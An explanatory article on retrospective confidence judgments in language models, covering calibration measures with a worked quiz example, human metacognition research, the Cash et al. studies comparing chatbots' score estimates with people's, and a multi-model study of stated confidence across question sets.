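# Confidence judgments after answering: why language models tend to stay overconfident

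## What a confidence judgment after answering is, and how it is scored

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, usually overestimate how many questions in a set they got right when asked afterward. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), which compared four chatbots with people, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini often judged their scores less accurately after answering the questions than before.

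A retrospective judgment is an estimate of one's own success made after answering but before learning the results, while a prospective judgment is made before answering. For example, a student's guess at an exam grade is prospective the night before the exam and retrospective on the way out of the hall. Either kind of judgment can cover a whole set of questions or only one. A total estimate is a single number for the set, such as "I got 16 of 20 right", and an item rating is a confidence figure for one answer, such as "80% sure".

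The difference between totals and items matters because the decline in ChatGPT and Gemini concerns estimates of totals. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) had models rate their confidence on single questions before and after answering, and the later ratings were generally better.

Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. Kale and *Beyond Calibration* (2026) borrow two terms from memory research, "feeling of knowing" for the rating before an answer and "judgment of learning" for the rating after it. Psychologists, however, normally use "judgment of learning" to mean a person's prediction, after studying an item, of whether they will remember it in a later test.

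Stated confidence is confidence that a model writes out in words or numbers. Researchers can also infer confidence without asking the model for it. A language model builds its text from small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can read these probabilities from the model's output layer if the company that runs the model allows access. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D serve as a confidence measure. For open questions, researchers can use a method called P(True), in which the model first answers, a second prompt asks whether that answer is true or false, and the probability of "true" becomes the score. Without access to probabilities, researchers can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

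These methods do not always give the same result. In their review, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) report that token probabilities tend to follow accuracy from one answer to the next more closely than stated confidence does. An ordinary chatbot user sees only the stated confidence.

### Scoring a quiz of ten questions

Suppose a model answers ten quiz questions and rates its confidence in each answer. Six answers are right, with ratings of 90, 90, 80, 80, 80 and 80%. Four are wrong, with ratings of 90, 80, 70 and 70%.

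The simplest measure is estimated success minus actual success. A positive difference is called overconfidence, and a negative one underconfidence. The ten ratings average 81% and the accuracy is 60%, so the model is overconfident by 21 percentage points.

The same subtraction works for a total estimate. If the model adds up its ratings, it gets 8.1, so it would claim about 8 right answers when it has 6. But a total estimate is a separate request, and the model's reply may differ from the sum of its earlier ratings.

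Estimate error is the absolute distance between a total estimate and the true score, here 2. It can differ from overconfidence when both are averaged over several runs of the quiz. Suppose the model scores 6 on two occasions but estimates 8 the first time and 4 the second. Its average overconfidence is zero because the two errors cancel, but its average estimate error is still 2. Cash and colleagues report both measures for this reason and call the absolute one "calibration error."

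Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated from the confidence ratings of individual answers. One groups answers with equal or similar ratings, takes the absolute difference between average rating and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size.

| Rating | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 23 points |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0 points |
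| 70% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 70 points |

The quiz has an ECE of 0.3 × 0.233 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 0.21. Because the sample is so small, two answers account for two thirds of that, and ECE would drop to 0.11 if one of them were right instead of wrong. Real studies use far more questions and wider groups. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) sorts ratings into ten equal intervals and keeps an eleventh group for ratings of exactly 100%.

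In this quiz, ECE equals the overconfidence of 21 points only because no group's mean confidence is below its accuracy. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same value. Michael and colleagues therefore calculate overconfidence separately, as mean confidence minus accuracy.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the rating and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it doesn't require grouping the answers. Lower scores are better. An answer rated 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The quiz's Brier score is 0.261, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have been with a rating of 50% on every question.

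This penalty is lowest, on average, when the model's rating matches the answer's true chance of being right. If that chance is *s* and the rating is *p*, the expected penalty is *s*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *s*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*). The rating doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *s*. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the Brier score to the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

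*Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016), a study of human judgments, also splits the Brier score into parts. The score equals the spread of the results, plus the mismatch between ratings and accuracy within each group, minus the extent to which accuracy differs between the groups. For the quiz, that is 0.240 + 0.114 − 0.093. The subtracted part is credit for telling good answers from bad ones, and here it is smaller than the mismatch.

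That ability to tell good answers from bad is called discrimination. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a term from signal detection. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher rating than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. If a model rates two right answers at 90% and four at 80%, and rates four wrong answers at 90%, 80%, 70% and 70%, there are 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The wrong answer at 90% ties with two right answers and is rated above the other four, which gives 1 point. The wrong answer at 80% is rated below two right answers and ties with four, which gives 4 points. The two wrong answers at 70% are rated below all six right answers, which gives 6 points each. The total is 17 out of 24, or about 0.71.

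The model's ratings in the quiz are a rough guide to which answers are weak, but they average 21 points too high. Both can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, and overconfidence only on their average. The table compares the original ratings with two alternatives for the same ten answers, one with every rating lowered by 21 points and one with every rating set to 60%.

| Ratings | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
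|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 points | 0.21 | 0.261 | 0.71 |
| Each lowered by 21 points | 0 | 0.21 | 0.217 | 0.71 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Lowering every rating removes the overconfidence but leaves ECE unchanged, because some groups of answers are now rated too low. The flat 60% rating has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which answers to check. A claim that one model "knows what it knows" better than another means little unless it's clear which column it refers to.

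A real model's confidence can also help separate right answers from wrong ones and still be too high overall. Steyvers and Peters show this for the older GPT-3.5, whose token probabilities on multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.778. They also caution that AUROC tends to rise and fall with accuracy on the task, so a model that answers more questions correctly can appear to have become better at judging its own answers when it has only become better at the task.

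Mistakes in marking the answers also affect all five measures. In a test on 100 trivia questions, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) corrected the marks for four right answers by DeepSeek Flash and three by Claude Sonnet 5 that had been marked wrong, and dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer was disputed. On a set that size, each right answer marked wrong raises the model's measured overconfidence by about one percentage point.

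### Why people often judge better afterwards

People tend to judge their performance more accurately once they have done the task. The standard explanation starts from how people form confidence judgments. In *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, Koriat (1997) argued that people infer the strength of a memory from cues rather than reading it directly, and that their judgments are accurate only to the extent that those cues correlate with success.

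He sorted the cues into three kinds. Intrinsic cues are features of the material, such as how closely two words on a list are related or how obscure a quiz question is. Extrinsic cues are features of the setting and of how the person went about the task, such as the time available or the number of times an item came up. Mnemonic cues, or experience cues, are signs that a person notices while doing the task, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. An answer that comes at once feels more likely to be right than one that takes effort to find.

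Only the last kind of judgment has to come after the attempt. An estimate of the total can be made before or after, but the later estimate draws on more information, because a person who has not yet seen the questions cannot tell how obscure they are.

Fleming and colleagues compared confidence judgments made before and after a decision on the same task. Their 39 volunteers (after exclusions) looked at two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and decided which held more. They did this 200 times at a fixed difficulty, without feedback. They rated their confidence after every decision, and before every fifth one they also predicted whether they would get it right. The later ratings were better calibrated and discriminated better between correct and incorrect decisions. The researchers could not distinguish the AUROC of the earlier ratings from 0.5. Volunteers tended to give higher ratings after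 quicker decisions, which fits the idea that people use ease as a cue.

The volunteers' overconfidence, however, did not differ significantly before and after a decision. They were overconfident at both points, and those who rated themselves too highly before a decision also tended to do so after it.

The gain may not mean much, because the volunteers made their predictions before the dots appeared. The difficulty was fixed, so the best they could do was give their average success rate each time. They made the later ratings after seeing the dots. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, dealt with this problem by adding a middle condition. Participants worked on an anagram for 20 seconds, saw a word flash up, and said whether it was the solution. One group rated its confidence before seeing the word, another after seeing it but before responding, and a third after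 responding.

Higher confidence went with higher accuracy in all three groups, most strongly among those who gave their rating after responding. Each step up the four-point scale multiplied the odds of a correct response by about 1.9 in that group, 1.5 for those who had seen the word but not responded, and 1.3 for those who had seen nothing (converted from the regression results). The difference between 1.9 and 1.3 is well supported. The difference between 1.9 and 1.5 only just reached significance, on a one-sided test (p = 0.046), so there is only weak evidence that responding strengthens the link between confidence and accuracy beyond the effect of seeing the word.

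Experience cues can also mislead. Koriat cites work in which people who had seen the answers to general-knowledge questions beforehand recalled them faster and were more confident, possibly because of that speed. Effort is also an ambiguous cue, since confidence falls when an item demands more effort but rises when the person chooses to try harder (Koriat, 2015, *Knowing by Doing*).

Experience also doesn't improve every measure at once. In Koriat's 1997 experiments, people studied pairs of words repeatedly and predicted which they would recall. With practice, their predictions better distinguished the pairs they would remember from those they would forget, which is better discrimination, but became too low overall, which is worse calibration. Anyone who looked only at the totals would have concluded that practice had harmed their self-knowledge. People's judgments therefore tend to improve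 with experience, but more reliably in discrimination than in overall level.

### What a model has in view afterwards

A language model asked for a retrospective judgment works from the text of the conversation, which normally contains the questions and the model's own answers. The text contains no mark scheme, and nothing in it labels an answer right or wrong unless someone has added feedback.

*CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before and after answering as estimates of two different probabilities. Before answering, the model estimates its chance of success given only the question. Afterwards, it estimates the chance that its answer is correct, given the question, its reasoning and the answer. Both estimates can be well calibrated even when they differ. For example, a model that solves a certain type of problem seven times in ten should estimate a 70% chance of success beforehand, but a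 much lower chance after writing a solution with a visible error.

Experimenters differ in how much text they give the model. Cash and colleagues ran their sessions by hand in ordinary chat windows, with a short practice round that included feedback and a main round that did not. Some other studies start a fresh prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), this prompt contains the question, four answer options and the model's earlier choice, and asks for one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", with no reasoning allowed. *Beyond Calibration* lets the model reason step by step first, then shows it the question again with the answer it generated. A model that gets back its full reasoning can find a contradiction or an abandoned attempt in it, whereas a model that gets back a single letter has little to examine beyond the question.

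The people in these experiments had no mark scheme either, but they could remember how the answering went. Cash and colleagues argue that language models lack cues of that kind. Even so, a model estimating its total score after a quiz has much more information than it had for its first guess, because the conversation now includes every question. On intrinsic cues alone, the second estimate should be closer. But the conversation may also include the model's own item ratings, which can make the estimate less accurate. In the invented quiz, adding them up gives the claim of 8 right answers out of 10.

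## Chatbots and people on the same tasks

Cash and colleagues had chatbots answer a series of questions, rate their confidence after each answer, and estimate at the end of the same chat how many answers they had gotten right. People did the same tasks, so the results can show whether chatbots misjudge themselves more than people do, and whether answering the questions helps either group judge itself more accurately.

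The article appeared in the journal *Memory & Cognition* in July 2025 and reports five studies. The human participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

| Study | Task | Dates | Models | Chats per model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick the winners of American football games | November 2023 to January 2024 | ChatGPT-3.5, Bard | 9 and 10 | 502 |
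| 2 | Pick the winners of nine Oscars | 9 March 2024 | ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 15 | 106 |
| 3 | Guess what a sketch shows | May to June 2024 | ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30 | 164 |
| 4 | Answer trivia questions | January to February 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100 | 110 |
| 5 | Answer questions about one university | March 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100 | 110 |

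Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures describe the chatbots of 2023 to early 2025. Bard was the earlier name of Google's Gemini.

The researchers chose tasks on which a chatbot was likely to make mistakes. In the Psychonomic Society podcast interview *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Cash and Oppenheimer explained that a chatbot asked for a country's capital would answer correctly and be justifiably certain, which would reveal little about its confidence judgments. The results therefore can't be applied to questions that a chatbot can look up.

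### Forecasts of football games and Oscars

In Study 1, each chatbot received a spreadsheet of earlier results every Tuesday and picked a winner for each of the coming week's 12 to 16 games. It rated its confidence in each pick from 50% ("Toss-Up") to 100% ("Guaranteed") and then estimated how many picks would be correct. About 50 new people did the same each week and earned one cent per correct pick and ten cents for an accurate total. ChatGPT refused to read the spreadsheet in the last week, so the study has nine weeks of data for ChatGPT and ten for Bard.

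People picked 60.6% of winners and estimated they had picked 58.7%, so they were slightly underconfident. ChatGPT picked 66.4% and estimated 67.1%, a difference chance could easily explain. Bard picked 56.7% and estimated 65.7%. Its 9-point overconfidence was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

ChatGPT's estimates were also more accurate than people's, with an average error of 9.4 percentage points against 15.7. But a well-chosen constant estimate would have done about as well. ChatGPT's estimates hardly changed from week to week (their standard deviation was 2.2 points), while its actual success rate had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. With results that variable, a forecaster who gave the correct long-run average every week would still miss by about 10 points on average.

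In Study 2, the day before the Oscars, people and chatbots predicted the winner from five nominees in each of nine categories, given information such as each film's review scores and box-office revenue. People got 3.65 right on average and estimated 4.29. ChatGPT got 5.20 right on average and estimated 5.83. Its overconfidence was not significant (p = 0.111), but 15 chats are too few to rule it out. Relative to its variability, ChatGPT's overconfidence was somewhat larger than people's, which was significant because the sample was larger (106 people).

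Gemini got an average of 6.13 categories right and estimated 6.13, because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In individual chats, its estimate was off by 0.80 categories on average. All 15 chats concerned the same ceremony, so if the favourites had lost that night, every chat that picked them would have looked overconfident.

Both studies collected only retrospective estimates, which participants gave after making their forecasts but before anyone knew the outcomes. Without earlier estimates for comparison, the studies can't show whether doing the task changes a model's judgment of itself.

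### Sketches, trivia and facts about a university

In Studies 3 to 5, people and chatbots were asked for a total before the task as well as after. For Study 3, five amateur artists each drew the same 25 words, with 20 seconds per drawing. Each person or chatbot saw one artist's drawings and guessed what they showed. People had 15 seconds per drawing.

Study 4 used trivia questions that would take several steps to look up. For example, participants judged whether more or fewer than 75 Major League Baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The correct number was 69. Study 5 used information from an unnamed private university that was not publicly available online. Participants judged, for example, whether one sports team had higher grades than another, or whether the most expensive jacket in the bookstore cost more than $125. Each question in both studies had two possible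 answers, so guessing would give about 11 right out of 22 in Study 4 and 15 out of 30 in Study 5.

Each task began with a practice round, after which participants learned the correct answers. The practice round had five sketches in Study 3, three trivia questions in Study 4, and one question from each of three categories in Study 5. Participants then predicted their score in the main round, where they got no feedback. In Study 5 they gave a separate estimate for each category of ten questions, and the researchers added the three estimates.

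Participants had seen a few examples of the task and knew how those had gone before they made their prospective estimates, so the estimates had some basis.

The table gives average scores, estimates and estimate errors.

| Task | Participant | True score | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (of 20) | People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
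| | ChatGPT | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 1.47 | 3.67 |
| | Gemini | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | 9.10 | 13.47 |
| Trivia (of 22) | People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 | 3.51 | 3.72 |
| | ChatGPT | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
| | Gemini | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 | 4.94 | 6.65 |
| | Sonnet | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 | 2.15 | 1.44 |
| | Haiku | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| University (of 30) | People | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 | 4.84 | 4.28 |
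| | ChatGPT | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 | 6.39 | 6.62 |
| | Gemini | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 | 1.57 | 3.58 |
| | Sonnet | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| | Haiku | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 | 3.98 | 3.64 |

### Which estimates rose and which fell

In all three studies, Gemini was more confident after answering than before. The most extreme case was the sketch task, where Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards claimed more than 14. This is more surprising because Gemini had received feedback on five practice sketches before predicting. If those were as hard as the others, it would have got all five wrong in almost four chats out of five, and then predicted about 10 right answers just after learning that it had none. In the Psychonomic Society interview, Oppenheimer compared Gemini to people who are bad at a skill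 and therefore can't tell how bad they are.

Gemini's overestimate also grew on the university questions, although its initial prediction was much more accurate there. The prediction was only about one question too high, but its estimate after answering was 3.6 questions too high.

In the sketch task, ChatGPT's confidence rose from 13.23 before the task to 16.07 afterward. Its predictions were more accurate than people's, but its later estimates were worse than theirs. In the trivia and university tasks, its estimate barely changed because it was far too high to begin with. ChatGPT answered little more than half of the university questions correctly, but estimated almost 23 out of 30 both before and after. The error in that estimate grew by 0.23 of a question, which was statistically significant but of no practical importance.

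Haiku's confidence fell after answering but remained too high. Its estimate was only half a question above its true score in the trivia task. In the university task, the drop was smaller and the estimate was still 3.4 questions too high. Haiku was the only model whose estimate error shrank in both studies that included it. These results contradict Bittel's statement in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's news article about the research, that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. In the preprint's more careful abstract, Cash and colleagues wrote that the models "often fail to adjust", and singled out ChatGPT and Gemini.

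Sonnet was the other exception. It was underconfident about the trivia questions both before and after answering them. On the university questions, its estimate was slightly too low beforehand and about one question too high afterward. Its confidence rose in both studies, which reduced its estimate error on the trivia questions and increased it on the university questions.

People's estimates fell in all three studies. In two of them, the drop brought the average closer to the true score. In the trivia task, people had predicted their score almost perfectly, so the drop made them underconfident, and they claimed fewer right answers than guessing would produce. They were also slightly underconfident about the football games. The trivia result doesn't fit the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence grows with difficulty. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reports that this effect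 is weaker in models than in people.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet gave higher estimated totals after answering in every comparison, while Haiku and people gave lower ones. Whether the change helped depended on the first estimate. Sonnet improved its trivia estimate by raising it because the first one was too low, but people's first trivia estimate was about right, so lowering it didn't help.

This complicates the conclusion that people learn about their performance from experience and models mostly do not. Cash and colleagues base it on whether the error shrank from the first estimate to the second. That can happen because someone noticed how the task was going, or because someone who always becomes more cautious happened to start too high.

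The human evidence is also weaker than the summary suggests. The error in people's estimates fell significantly in the sketch task (p = 0.003), marginally in the university task (p = 0.07) and not at all in the trivia task. On an earlier poster covering the first three studies, Cash and colleagues reported that the drop in people's average overconfidence about the sketches was not significant (p = 0.36). So in the sketch task, people's individual estimates got closer to their scores, but their average overconfidence did not change much.

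### Did better rounds lead to higher estimates?

A more direct test is to compare rounds of the same task. If a model noticed how well it was doing, the chats in which it scored higher should end with higher estimates. The article doesn't report this correlation, but its statistics are detailed enough to work it out roughly. The standard deviation (SD) of the difference between estimate and score depends on the correlation *r* between them:

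SD(difference)² = SD(score)² + SD(estimate)² − 2 × *r* × SD(score) × SD(estimate)

In the trivia task, ChatGPT's scores had a standard deviation of 1.96, and its retrospective estimates had one of 0.66. The average difference between them was 3.40, and the reported t value of 16.87 over 100 chats implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about 2.02. From these figures, the correlation between estimates and scores is *r* = 0.08, which is practically zero.

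The same calculation for all four models in the trivia and university tasks gives correlations between about −0.17 and 0.11. With 100 chats, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. Haiku's correlations were slightly negative in both tasks. It seems to have lowered its estimates regardless of how well each chat had gone.

People's correlations on these two tasks were also slightly negative. In the sketch task, however, people who scored higher tended to give higher estimates, with a correlation of about 0.30 before the main round and 0.37 after it. The correlations after the main round for ChatGPT and Gemini were about 0.2 and −0.3, but these are based on only 30 chats each and could easily be chance.

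The low correlations deserve little weight. On two-choice questions that people and models answer only a little better than chance, much of the variation in score is luck, which nobody can sense without feedback. The trivia and university tasks were therefore poorly suited to showing whether anyone learns from experience. The sketches gave people more to go on, because a person can usually tell whether they confidently recognized an owl or just guessed.

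### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Cash and colleagues also used the item ratings to test whether participants were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. They pooled all the answers from each group and calculated an AUROC.

| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Sonnet | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Oscars | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 | – | – |
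| Sketches | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Trivia | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| University | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Most of these values are poor, for people as well as models. They varied more by task than by participant. Everyone did reasonably well with the sketches, but nobody did with the university questions.

Gemini's 0.74 for the sketches means that its ratings were higher for its few right guesses than for most of its wrong ones, yet its estimated total was still 14 out of 20. The 0.74 is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.85) because Gemini made only about 28 right guesses in 600, but it fits the distinction between discrimination and overall level. A user could have used the ratings to find Gemini's most promising guesses, but would have been badly misled by believing any of its totals.

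Haiku, by contrast, had one of the better estimated totals in the trivia task but an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing. If Haiku had lowered its estimate because it recognised some of its answers as wrong, it should have given those answers lower ratings, and it did not. Averaging the AUROCs calculated within each chat gave Haiku 0.57, a weak signal at best. Its better estimate must have come mostly from something else, perhaps a general tendency to be less sure of its answers.

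Sonnet's results support the same conclusion. On the university questions, its ratings were almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones (0.52), yet its estimate of how many it got right was off by only 1.5 questions on average. A model can estimate its total well without being able to identify which answers are wrong, as long as the estimate roughly matches how well it does on questions of that kind.

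Averaging within participants also changes some of the comparisons with people. On the university questions, people then have an AUROC of 0.57, better than Sonnet and Haiku at 0.53 each, although the pooled figures show no difference. Cash and colleagues treat the averaged version as secondary because each participant answered so few questions. Across both versions, they made 28 comparisons between a model and people, and the model was better in 10, about equal in 14 and worse in 4.

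### One model many times, many people once

In 24 comparisons of estimate error, the models' estimates were more accurate than people's 13 times, equally accurate 4 times and less accurate 7 times. This count does not justify the conclusion that chatbots judge their own performance slightly better than people do.

 

People's estimates naturally vary more than a model's, because 110 people differ from one another while a hundred chats with one model are all runs of the same system. That variation raises estimate error even when it averages out. Before the trivia task, people's average prediction was only 0.37 below their average score, but their estimate error was 3.51. Haiku's average prediction was 1.60 too high, yet its estimate error was only 2.50, so by that measure it was significantly more accurate than people.

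The choice of measure can reverse the result. After the university questions, Gemini and Haiku both had a marginally lower estimate error than people. On average, however, Gemini overestimated its score by 3.6 questions and Haiku by 3.4, compared with 1.3 for people. The estimate error shows how far off a single person or chat is likely to be, while the average difference between estimated and actual scores is a better guide to whether models are more overconfident than people.

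Repetition affects the significance tests too. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot tends to give similar answers to a repeated question, so its chats aren't independent in the way that people are. More chats give a more precise picture of how a model handles these 22 trivia questions, but add little information about how it would handle a different 22. Gemini averaged 9.82 correct over 100 chats, with a standard deviation of 1.06, which is below the 11 expected from guessing. But someone who flipped a coin for each question would get ten or fewer right about 42% of the time, so Gemini may just have been unlucky with this set, and repeating the same questions can't settle that.

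The researchers could have made the chats more varied by raising the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. They kept the default settings because ordinary users have those. This is reasonable for a study of what users see, but it doesn't show how much the results depend on the settings.

They also argue that overconfidence persisted across a year and a half of new versions, so technical progress doesn't seem to have helped. The design can't really show this, because no two versions of a chatbot did the same task. ChatGPT-3.5 forecast football games, for example, while ChatGPT-4o answered trivia questions. A fair test of progress would give old and new versions the same questions.

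The researchers also list as a limitation that they compared average people with some of the best models on the market. Poor models rarely reach the public, but Prolific doesn't select its participants for good judgment. Experts might have been a fairer comparison.

One of the statistics in Study 5 is also wrong. The article reports t(99) = −4.06 for the change in both ChatGPT's and Gemini's estimate error, although ChatGPT's error grew by 0.23 and Gemini's by 2.01. The value is possible for ChatGPT if its errors before and after were almost the same in each chat, but it can't be right for Gemini. Gemini's errors had a standard deviation of 1.73 both before and after, so the standard deviation of the change was at most 3.46. Over 100 chats, that means a t value of at least 5.8 in size. This looks like a copying mistake, and it doesn't undermine the conclusion, because the correct value would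 make Gemini's decline more certain.

### Where the later totals may have come from

Cash and colleagues say the models failed to improve because they lack experience cues. That could explain why an estimate stays the same. It less easily explains why ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet became more confident every time, or why Haiku, which presumably also lacks them, became less confident. The researchers say Haiku deserves further study.

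A model's final estimate may also have been too high because its item ratings were too high. Those ratings were still in the chat when the model gave its final total, so it could have added them up or been influenced by a long list of high numbers. The experience of answering would then have had little effect on the estimate.

The rating scale makes overconfidence more likely in the trivia and university tasks. Each question had two possible answers, so the lowest rating allowed was 50%, for a random guess. A model that guessed throughout would be overconfident unless it chose 50% every time. The ratings could not add up to less than 11 out of 22 or 15 out of 30. Gemini scored 9.82 in the trivia task, so even the lowest possible ratings would have added up to more than its score.

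If a model's confidence ratings averaged 75%, the middle of the scale, adding them up would give an estimated score of 16.5 out of 22. Gemini's average estimate was 16.47. On the university questions, the same method would give 22.5 out of 30, and ChatGPT's estimate was 22.92. These matches could be coincidences, and the article's main text doesn't compare the models' estimates with the sums of their ratings. ChatGPT had also predicted about the same total before rating anything in the main round, so its ratings can't fully explain its estimate.

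In the trivia task, people clearly didn't add up their ratings to estimate how many answers they got right. Their estimates averaged 9.69, but no one's ratings could add up to less than 11. They may have treated a 50% rating as "I don't know this one" and left those answers out of the count, even though about half would be right by luck.

The floor can't explain Gemini's overestimate on the sketch task, which was the largest of all, because ratings there could go down to 0%. High ratings could still have raised its estimated total. Its estimate of 14.40 correct out of 20 would correspond to an average rating of 72%, for guesses that were right less than 5% of the time.

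A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. In some chats, the model would answer the questions without rating its answers, then estimate its total score. If Gemini's estimate no longer rose, the ratings would be the likely cause. In other chats, the model would estimate its total twice with no questions in between, to check whether the estimate rises just from being asked again.

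## Confidence ratings across many models and levels of difficulty

High confidence ratings on individual items may have raised the totals that chatbots gave in the Carnegie Mellon studies. Such ratings are common, but not universal. In a preregistered study from May 2026, Michael and colleagues asked 11 models how confident they were in individual answers to questions from six sets. Confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy averaged 79%. The models were far too confident on the hardest questions and not confident enough on the easiest.

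### Eleven models and six question sets

Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps at length before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The researchers classed the other six as chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, and the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1.

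Four of the six question sets were existing tests: BoolQ (true-or-false trivia), SciQ (multiple-choice science questions), SAT-EN (reading questions from the American college entrance exam) and LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from the law school entrance exam). On these, the model gave brief reasoning, its answer and its confidence in one reply. On HaluEval, the model instead received a ready-made answer, described as its own, and rated only how likely it was to be right. Nearly half of those answers were false. The sixth set, LifeEval, is new.

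The averages in this table come from the paper's figures for each model.

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | 86 | 58.6% | 84.0% | 25.5 points | −15 (o3), +55 (Llama 8B) |
| HaluEval | 1,790 | 52.1% | 68.9% | 16.8 points | +2 (o3), +44 (Sonnet 4) |
| BoolQ | 2,503 | 82.0% | 92.4% | 10.5 points | −3 (o3), +17 (Llama 8B) |
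| LifeEval | 751 | 53.4% | 60.6% | 7.2 points | −4 (Sonnet 4), +27 (Haiku 3) |
| SciQ | 995 | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 points | −15 (o3), +3 (Llama 8B) |
| SAT-EN | 173 | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 points | −22 (o3), +2 (Llama 8B) |

These figures differ slightly from the headline averages. Across the 66 combinations of model and question set, mean confidence is about 80% and mean accuracy about 73%. Weighting each set by its number of questions gives 81% and 72%. The main result holds either way, since the models are overconfident by 7 to 9 points on average.

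The models were overconfident in 40 of the 66 combinations and underconfident in the other 26. On the science and reading questions, every model except the smaller Llama was underconfident. The clearest exception to the general overconfidence was o3, which was underconfident on four sets and almost perfectly calibrated on LifeEval. It answered 97.7% of the reading questions correctly, but its average confidence was 75.6%.

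The difficulty of the logic puzzles depended on the model. o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the two Gemini models solved about 96% of them, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven models solved 37% of the same puzzles, with an average confidence of 78%. Accuracy differed by 59 points between the two groups, but confidence differed by only 16.

Overconfidence may depend on the response format as well as the difficulty of the questions. On the multiple-choice sets, models had to give a probability for every option, which may have made them consider the alternatives more carefully. On BoolQ, they gave a single number and were overconfident despite getting 82% right. The puzzle results are based on only 86 of the original 230 questions, because the researchers kept only those that all 11 models had answered in a usable form.

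Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and the two Llamas. Stated confidence usually had a slightly lower ECE, although other research has found token probabilities to be the better guide. As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison was unfair to token probabilities, because once a model has written in its reasoning that the answer must be C, the letter C becomes very probable as the next token, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

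### LifeEval, a test with known odds

A LifeEval question might ask a model to guess the age at which a 25-year-old American man will die, and to say how sure it is that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. The questions vary in the person's sex and age, and in the margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

The question isn't about a particular person, so the researchers calculate the true chance of success from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For each age within the margin, they multiply the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of then dying at it, and add the results. Suppose a woman has reached 90, and the chance of dying is 20% at 90, 25% at 91 and 30% at 92 (invented figures). A guess of 91 with a margin of one year has a 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.30, or 58%, chance of being correct. A model that stated 70% confidence would be 12 percentage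 points overconfident.

This scoring removes luck and measures difficulty objectively, as 1 minus the success rate of the best possible guess. That success rate averaged 56.8%, and every model except the smaller Llama came within 4 points of it. The models therefore guessed about equally well and differed mainly in their confidence.

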